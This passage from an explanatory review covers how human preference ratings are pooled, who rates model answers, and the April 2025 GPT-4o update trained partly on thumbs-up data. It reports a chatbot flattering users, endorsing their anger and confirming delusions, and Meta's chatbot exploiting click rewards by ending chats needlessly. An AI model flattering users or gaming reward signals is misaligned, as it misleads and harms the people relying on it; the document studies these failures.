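Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the pooled data but train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested this on comparisons in which half the labels were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and the training data didn't identify which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The rate was 13% for a model that predicted a range, when answers were compared by the bottom 1% of their ranges. This method's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

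The improvement came from judging answers by the bottom of their score range, since the same model did worse (32%) than the ordinary one when judged by its average score. This method sides with whoever likes an answer least. That is appropriate for instructions for a crime, but it would also penalise a political argument that most people welcome and a few detest.

Other voting rules can also be applied to pooled comparisons. Nash learning would always give A in the three-answer example, because A wins both of its match-ups. It follows majority rule, so it would also give A in the original two-answer example, against the interests of the forty. Aouad and colleagues instead change the loss so that it counts only whether the reward model agrees with each choice, not by how much. This ranks answers by average utility if raters' preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In a 2025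 test on simulated people modelled on real users, their method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. It doesn't help in their 70–30 example, where preferences are lopsided and A still gets most of the labels.

A rule that serves the whole population well can still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that can overlap, and lets the answers a user gets depend on the groups she belongs to. The paper tests this approach on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The learning methods used one simulated comparison per person. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group, where 1 means the method does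 as well as the best single mix for that group.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one group for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Learning from the whole population raised average satisfaction with the coffees but left the worst-served group less satisfied than if the coffees had been served at random. The group-aware method did better for every group tested. When the simulated choices were noisy, its worst-served group still fared better on average than under methods that treat everyone alike. At the highest noise level, however, one version did slightly worse on the coffees than serving them at random. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. Whoever chooses the groups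 decides which minorities the method protects. Smaller groups also need more data for the same guarantee.

Wojtowicz and colleagues build such protection into the objective by maximising average utility subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. Their method requires an estimate of what each person prefers and how strongly, and someone has to decide how much average utility to give up to protect the people who would lose most.

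Developers could also ask raters for more than a single choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal which types of rater are in the pool, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. Picking one winner per prompt discards the other acceptable answers, and Chua and colleagues would rather keep every answer that is valid from some cultural point of view.

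The 79% is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each judgement had been an independent random draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more acceptable answers. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, since they show that some discarded answers reflected coherent local or practical concerns. The study doesn't train a model, so it can't show whether keeping those answers would improve one.

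In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that each user should have a personal model because people should be free to define their own preferences. The paper cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. With personal models, sixty people in the two-answer example would get A and forty would get B, and nobody's labelling habits would affect anyone else's answer.

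Gârbacea acknowledges that personal models could trap users in filter bubbles, lock in their current values or manipulate them, and proposes safety limits that apply to everyone. People will disagree about those limits too, and giving each user a different answer can't settle that disagreement. It also can't settle disagreements about any other decision that affects more than one person, such as who receives a donated kidney, one of the cases Wojtowicz and colleagues study.

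## Who rates model answers, and whether the ratings are preferences

Before anyone fits a reward model to human feedback, someone has recruited the raters, tested them, told them what to look for, paid them and dismissed some of them. Each of these steps affects whose ratings carry weight in the data. Some raters may also have clicked on an answer without preferring it, and no rule for combining the clicks can correct this.

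### From recruitment to data

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) documents in unusual detail how Meta's Community Alignment dataset was made. In total, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons between answers. A data-labelling company hired the raters and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They began with ten practice tasks, nearly a tenth of which were attention tests where only one answer was related to the prompt. Anyone who failed two of these tests was removed. Auditors also read samples of the raters' written reasons. In all, the project removed more than 350 people. Raters were instructed to use their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

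Meta wanted the raters in each country to resemble its users of generative AI in age, sex and education, and to match the best available figures on ethnicity. The labelling company could usually invite the right mix of people, but those who completed the work were a different mix. In India, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35. In the United States, 42% had at least some graduate education, only 8% had no education beyond secondary school, and about twice as many were on the left as on the right. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, which probably kept out less educated people in the four countries outside the United States. After a second round of recruitment, Zhang and colleagues selected 2,215 people balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, but not by education, and they warn against treating this group as fully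 representative.

Earlier datasets relied on far fewer people. Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data contain 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters. According to Zhang and colleagues, 28 of those raters made most of the comparisons, which is more than 3,000 each on average. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic screened raters differently in 2022. OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, and the researchers settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic chose crowd workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreement, and let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

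Outsiders know less about current practice. Coyne's 2026 review still relies on those 2022 papers for both companies, and describes technical reports' reasons for such choices as often partial, implicit or missing. Meta's disclosures concern a public research dataset, whose raters may differ from those who rate the company's commercial models.

### How results change with the sample

PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, was an early attempt to find out how much the choice of raters matters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations on topics of their choice. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening prompt of each conversation,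 and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that did not show the number.

PRISM's pool of raters was broad for its time, but everyone spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues say it leaned towards white, Western and educated people. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset covering several countries, also criticises PRISM's Western slant.

The ranking of the 21 models depended on which participants were counted. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because almost any of the ten best models could come first when Kirk and colleagues drew groups of 100 people at random.

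They also simulated letting a small group choose the model it rated highest, then checked how much everyone else liked that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the United States, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants did slightly better than representative groups for the population on average, but worse for people who were not white, a harm that the average would have hidden. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model won at most 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

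Groups also talked about different topics, which complicates all these comparisons. Women and non-binary participants raised gender more often than men did, and older participants asked more about elections and travel. Each model is better on some topics than others, so two groups with identical tastes could rank the models differently just because they asked different questions.

### When everyone rates the same answers

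PRISM contains 40 cases in which two or more people rated an identical answer to an identical prompt. Their scores differed by 35.4 points on average, compared with 5.8 points when one person scored the same answer more than once. Topic choice can't explain the larger difference, and differing values may not either, since many of these exchanges were greetings. Eight people gave "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores ranging from 21 to 100. Some people may simply tend to give higher scores than others.

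Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, controlled the topic by design. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers from one shared pool, all of them to prompts related to gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. (These figures come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than the size of the rating.)

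Models trained on liberals' ratings improved in emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 3.4 points more than training on men's. But members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ali and colleagues found that how they handled disagreement mattered even more than which group they chose, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating.

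Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples in the same five countries. Participants chose between four answers to everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips. Three answers expressed contrasting values, for example traditional, secular and balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default. Preferences varied widely within each country but, on these values, much less between countries. A pool with the right number of Brazilians can therefore still misrepresent what Brazilians prefer.

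The survey also compared people's choices with answers that 21 language models gave in English. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure probably understates how many people are content with standard answers, because it excludes every choice of the Llama default, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded the default because it usually expressed secular or individualistic values, which gave those values two of the four options.

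Raters can choose only from the answers they are shown, so a representative pool of raters isn't enough to learn what people prefer. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases. Asking it to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Someone who would have preferred a religious reply to a question about grief can't record that preference if all four replies are secular.

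### Whose opinions reward models match

Researchers can also test whose opinions a finished reward model resembles. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven publicly available reward models from 2023 to score each possible reply to questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted each model's scores into shares that add up to one, as if the model were a population, and compared them with the share of each demographic group that had given each reply.

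The models most closely matched less formally educated people from the American South. The order of groups from closest to weakest match tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. How well a model matched people depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM's questions, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 for the worst model to 0.93 for the best, where 1 is perfect.

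This result is hard to trace to any group of raters. If a reward model gives every reply a similar score, its opinions will seem evenly divided, so it will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. That might be why people with strong political ideologies were among the worst matched. Some of the labels also did not come from people, since the project that produced UltraRM, one of the seven models, used preferences supplied by GPT-4.

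Research on finished language models has found a different pattern. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback had moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated Americans. Both findings are weak evidence about whose opinions current systems favour, because they concern old models and depend on survey questions, which few people put to a chatbot in that form.

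Using a language model as the rater doesn't avoid the problem. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content moderation judgements with those of people from different groups. For models profiled on three of the datasets, the judgements were closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania and furthest from those of young men in sub-Saharan Africa.

### Ratings without a settled preference

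*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption made so far that a rating is a preference, even if it came from the wrong person. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart.

They place ratings on a scale according to how much each one reveals about the rater's values:

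| Kind of rating | What happened | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no opinion but had to answer | Nothing |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the task, or the task was badly designed | Nothing |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Something, but the view may change with the wording |
| Genuine preference | The rater had a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | The most |

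A settled preference should last over time, survive a change of wording, predict what the person does, and fit with their other views. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the first two properties on existing data.

PRISM found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. Yet the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if the more consistent raters supplied many more pairs, so the 20% figure makes the typical rater look more consistent than they were.

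The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

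The 57% share of non-attitudes comes from 44 cases that had all already failed the test, so it doesn't apply to ratings in general. Kirk and colleagues, who did not select for disagreement, found a median difference of one point between a person's repeated scores. That may make ratings look more stable than they are, because most of the repeats were identical answers to a single prompt and don't show whether an opinion lasts. Ghafouri and colleagues define a non-attitude partly by whether there is anything to have a view about, so inconsistent scores for greetings were bound to end up in that category.

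The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The second version referred to maximising power output, so someone who knows little about reactors could have missed the danger. That would be a factual mistake, and it wouldn't show that the rater had no view on sabotage.

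Neither test can catch people who consistently answer a different question from the one intended. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both will answer the same way whenever a question is repeated. Even a question about a date can be ambiguous. Chua and colleagues point out that Malaysia's independence can mean 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

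### Whether filtering creates a new selection gap

The obvious remedy is to drop inconsistent raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also say that filtering moved average ratings by more than 13 points, but in their detailed results, 13.19 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, with the more consistent half rating prompts as more harmful. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

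Suppose 200 people judge whether a prompt is harmful. Of the 100 consistent raters, 55 say it is, and of the 100 inconsistent raters, 40 do. Overall, 47.5% call it harmful, so the majority verdict is that it is not. Removing the inconsistent raters raises the share to 55% and reverses the verdict. In the weighting identity, filtering sets the inconsistent raters' weights to zero, and the average shifts because the weights are correlated with the ratings.

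Whether the shift is an improvement depends on why inconsistent raters see less harm. Someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50, so random ratings will look lenient on prompts that attentive people score at 80, and removing them will correct an error. But people who are torn about a prompt may be more tolerant than people who are sure, and removing them would then exclude their point of view. The 13-point gap fits both explanations. Mild prompts could distinguish the two, because random raters would score those prompts too high, while tolerant people would score them low.

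Consistency doesn't guarantee care, either. A rater who gives every prompt 100 never contradicts herself and would survive any such filter.

Checking the demographics of the remaining raters would probably not reveal a gap, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, personality and similar traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. The filtered pool could keep the same share of women and conservatives but take a stricter view of harm, and reweighting by those traits couldn't undo the change. A gentler approach would be to ask people some questions twice and give unstable answers less weight, which they also suggest for partly consistent raters. They leave open whether any of this produces better reward models.

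### What raters are for

Calling a pool of raters biased makes sense only if we know what the raters are supposed to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, like a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer because its members represent the public.

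| Role of the raters | Example | Ideal pool | Is an unrepresentative pool a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would | No |
| Evidence of a fact | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Only if it lacks that knowledge or experience |
| Evidence of a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Usually |
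| Authority | Should a chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A random, representative sample of the public | Yes |

OpenAI's raters in 2022 were there to apply the preferences of the company's researchers. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and choosing raters who agreed with them was a sensible way to do it. A critic would do better to object that a few researchers' preferences should not govern a product that so many people use than to complain that the raters were unlike the public.

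Representation also matters for some questions of fact, because people who have experienced a kind of harm may recognise it when others don't. A pool of raters that judges harm therefore needs variety, but it doesn't need to include each group in proportion to its share of the population.

Coyne thinks raters can hold authority, the most demanding role, only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to be bound by their ratings. PRISM and Community Alignment balanced some of their participants by age, sex and ethnicity, but those participants were paid volunteers, and no developer had promised to follow their ratings. The ratings are better understood as evidence of what people think. Coyne also warns that a company could keep control while claiming that the public had decided, and so appear to pass on responsibility for any harm.

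Whether to filter out inconsistent raters also depends on their role. If raters are judging a medicine's dose, someone who contradicts herself is an unreliable source, and dropping her is reasonable. If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, indecision is part of the result, and dropping undecided raters makes opinion look more settled than it is. If raters hold authority, dropping someone for wavering takes away her vote, and elections don't require voters to be consistent over time.

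Developers often leave the rater's role unclear. Coyne cites OpenAI's instruction to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't tell a rater whether to apply the company's standards, her community's or her own. Some disagreement in the resulting data may come from raters understanding their role differently. A single comparison can also involve several roles, since an answer about a contested election can be accurate, badly phrased and politically slanted.

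Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for each quality from raters suited to judge it. Doctors might check the doses while a representative sample judges what is offensive. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against offence when they conflict. Coyne concedes that this decision could belong to the designers, experts or the public.

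## Thumbs-up data and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Unlike paid raters, who judge whichever answers a developer shows them, chatbot users choose whether to rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they usually don't. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after training it partly on these ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

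OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out in the week of the withdrawal, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer explanation, followed on 2 May 2025. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how ChatGPT uses its memory of a user and how recent its training data were. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

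An added signal can do this even if nobody touches the primary one. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the frank answer leads by 0.2 − 0.6w. Once w passes one-third, training favours flattery. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

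Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy either, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' unease and launched the model.

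The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

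There is little reason to doubt these facts about OpenAI's conduct, since the company was well placed to know them and several of them embarrass it. Its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may have caused the problem in combination, and it says user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. Neither post mentions retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct test.

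The two posts also describe thumbs data differently. The first presents it as a normal part of training, and the second as something this update added. Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in another way. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) notes that OpenAI had already used feedback from ChatGPT users to help train reward models that reduced factual errors in GPT-4.

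The trouble began before this update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who had had "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

### Who clicks, when they click and what a click records

Thumbs data can mislead a developer because the people who click are unusual, because they click at unusual moments, or because a click records how pleasant an answer was rather than how good it was. Having every user rate every answer would fix the first two problems but not the third, since people would still reward pleasant answers that misled them.

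Few people rate responses, but there is little direct evidence that those who do are unusual. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks and found ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. With a rate that low, the people who gave ratings could be very unrepresentative, but the rate alone doesn't show that they are. When Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about feedback in May 2023, 63% were men and more than three-quarters were under 35. However, they recruited people through social media, developer forums and a paid-survey site, so these figures may mostly reflect who uses those sites.

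OpenAI did not describe the people whose ratings it used. Its A/B test also covered usage patterns, which include people who never rate anything. If those patterns were favourable too, the explanation can't be only that people who rate responses are unusual. But OpenAI did not say which of its measures looked good.

The evidence on timing is better, and most of it comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night. They often skipped the button when a character asked a clarifying question, then clicked it on the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up clicks therefore gave long answers higher scores than useful questions. The balance of positive and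 negative clicks also varied between uses such as romantic role play and image generation, so the model could predict clicks from the topic without judging the answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) show the effects of training on such clicks. They used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages, often to end a chat warmly. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it, at different weights, with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

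| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot trained with the largest weight sometimes ended conversations for no good reason, and it answered one user's gibberish with a series of farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Training for those hearts changed the chatbot's tone for everyone, including the vast majority who never click.

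Nie and colleagues think that clicks at the end of conversations reproduce the problem OpenAI had with ChatGPT. That is plausible, but OpenAI didn't discuss when people clicked in its posts. It blamed a focus on short-term feedback, and in the second post it added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Both points are mainly about what a click records.

The strongest evidence that users give a thumbs-up to pleasant responses comes from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to identify which of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations could distort a person's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or writing every message someone sends in a relationship. All three kinds of conversation received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

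The study also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. People who had apparently come to believe something false still gave more positive ratings than average. People who had acted against their own values gave far fewer, and many expressed regret in the conversation, for example after sending a message Claude had drafted. This makes sense, because people can mark down an answer for harming them only if they realise that it did, and people who hold a false belief don't know it is false.

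These ratings apply to whole conversations and do not show how the same people would have rated franker answers. People who ask a chatbot about their relationships may also rate more generously than people who ask it to fix code, although the pattern was similar across subjects. Meta's heart data support the same conclusion. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request.

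### Correcting for missing ratings

Ratings are "missing not at random" if the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. This happens if unhappy users click more often than happy ones. The most common correction is post-stratification, which estimates satisfaction within groups and then averages those estimates, weighting each group by its true share of the population.

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations, and people rate those about tax ten times as often as those about recipes.

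| | Recipes | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Users who were satisfied | 90% | 50% |
| Conversations rated | 1% | 10% |
| Thumbs-up | 72 | 100 |
| Thumbs-down | 8 | 100 |

Of the 280 ratings, 172 (61%) are positive, but tax conversations account for 71% of the ratings and only 20% of all conversations. The true figure is 82%, which comes from weighting each topic by its share of conversations (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%).

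The best-known success of this approach is a poll on the 2012 US presidential race, run on the Xbox games console and described in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015). The respondents were overwhelmingly male and mostly young. The researchers divided them into many small groups by characteristics such as age, sex, education and past vote, used a statistical model to stabilize the estimates for groups with few members, and weighted each group by its share of the electorate. The adjusted results were in line with those of leading poll analysts. This worked because the Xbox users in each group had much the same voting intentions as other voters in that group.

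Chatbot ratings probably don't meet that condition. Suppose that within each topic, unhappy users are three times as likely to click as happy ones. Recipes still get 72 thumbs-up but now get 24 thumbs-down, and tax gets 100 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down. Of all ratings, 35% are positive. Weighting by topic raises this to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25%, or 65%, which is still 17 points too low.

A developer who knows that unhappy users click three times as often can divide the thumbs-down counts by three, which restores the original table and the correct answer of 82%. But the developer can't work out that ratio from the ratings alone. The 72 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down clicks on recipes could come from a service that satisfies 90% of people, with 1% of happy users and 3% of unhappy ones clicking. They could equally come from a service that satisfies 75%, with 1.2% of everyone clicking.

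Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), both at Cisco, tested this kind of correction in a simulation in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took thousands of answers that GPT-4 had scored, counted those with high scores as good, and sorted the answers into 18 topics. They then simulated users who rated only some of the answers, at rates that varied by topic and between good and bad answers. The true share of good answers was 62.5%.

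Their preferred method adds two rough assumptions from outside the data: that happy users rate about 7% of answers, and that unhappy users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from the truth.

| Most that unhappy users could out-click happy ones | Plain average of ratings | Weighted by topic | With outside assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
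| Equal rates | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

Morandi and Viswanathan's summary gives the error of the plain average as 25 to 43 points, but their detailed results include errors as low as 2.5 points. The corrected error is between 4 and 13 points throughout. When the rates are equal, the correction increases the error because it adjusts for a bias that isn't there. In the main test, where the rates differed by up to a factor of ten, every version of their model without the outside assumptions was off by 22 to 33 points.

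Morandi and Viswanathan suggest choosing the assumptions from the counts on a developer's dashboard. This is difficult because those counts also depend on how good the service is. Two thumbs-down for every thumbs-up could mean that half of users are happy and the unhappy ones click twice as often, or that 80% are happy and the unhappy ones click eight times as often. They reply that their assumptions are loose enough to allow for such errors, but their calculation covers only services that satisfy between 30% and 70% of users.

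The corrected estimate is also imprecise. In the main test, its 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%. Such intervals contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but they are too wide for a developer to tell whether an update made a chatbot slightly better or worse. Asking people to judge a random sample of 400 conversations would give a margin of error of about five points. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking their method against a small set of human-judged conversations.

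More importantly for the GPT-4o episode, the simulated users gave a thumbs-up only to good answers and a thumbs-down only to bad ones. Reweighting real clicks can at best estimate how many people would have given an answer a thumbs-up. If most ChatGPT users enjoyed the flattery, a perfect correction would have shown that they did, and OpenAI would have had even more reason to launch.

### The case for user feedback

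Users know things that paid raters don't, such as what they meant by a question and whether the answer worked. OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A study of a public chatbot, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), supports this. Paid workers were more likely to rate a message as good if users had liked it, and much less likely if users had disliked it.

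Clicks also predict behaviour. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts or thumbs-up more often on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, and those who gave more thumbs-down were less likely. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, their reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts each version received, so a developer could use the score to spot an unpopular update before release. But a flattering chatbot may also keep people coming back, so neither result shows that clicks measure quality.

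Written complaints may be more useful than clicks. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 real cases in which a user had objected to an answer. They asked two language models to improve each answer, once with the user's comment and once without.

| Problems fixed in real conversations | Without the comment | With the comment |
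|---|---|---|
| Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) | 26% | 53% |

They then selected the cases in which only the revision that used the comment had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the two revisions. It preferred the fixed answer in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. Developers who rely on AI judges could wrongly conclude that user feedback is useless because the judges miss what it fixed.

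The results from real conversations need some caution because "fixed" means that another model rated the revision as having dealt with the user's complaint, and human checks matched those ratings only weakly (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If a sycophantic model gave in to a mistaken complaint, its revision might also count as fixed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only complaints that another model rated as relevant to anyone asking the same question, which excluded about half.

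Their second experiment avoids the problem because they inserted the errors into good answers themselves and so knew what a correct revision should contain. Human checks agreed much better there (0.81). A full explanation of the error raised the share of corrected answers by 9 percentage points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller one. Telling the models only that the answer was wrong raised it by 3 and 10 points. This is the closest equivalent to a thumbs-down, so even a complaint without an explanation carries some information. The experiment did not test praise, the kind of feedback that went wrong in ChatGPT.

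### Changes since April 2025

In its first post, OpenAI said it was revising how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to try out some models on volunteers first, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. Under that last rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs data.

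Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than clicks, so a company may be tempted to count returning users instead. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards by late 2025 but still treated returning users as a key measure of success. The investigation documented nearly 50 mental health crises allegedly linked to ChatGPT, including three deaths.

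Meta has limited the role of user clicks in training its chatbot. Nie and colleagues concluded that models of these clicks are unsuitable as a direct training reward because a chatbot learns to exploit their biases. Meta now uses predicted thumbs-up clicks only to help choose among several candidate answers, and the chatbot then learns to imitate the chosen ones. Trained raters supply the main reward. The company also watches for reward scores that rise too fast. A reward model trained on user conversations scored one version's answers higher than its predecessor's 71% of the time, yet people engaged with that version slightly less. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

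These limits keep the quirks of the thumbs button from affecting Meta's characters, but the company still judges each new version by how many people use it and how much they use it. The best versions raised the first measure by up to 8.8% and the second by up to 19.4%. A user who returns every day because a character agrees with everything she says would count towards both.

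## Public votes that rank chatbots

Arena is a public website where anyone can compare chatbots from rival companies. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie. The votes produce a public ranking, whereas thumbs-up clicks go to the company that runs the chatbot.

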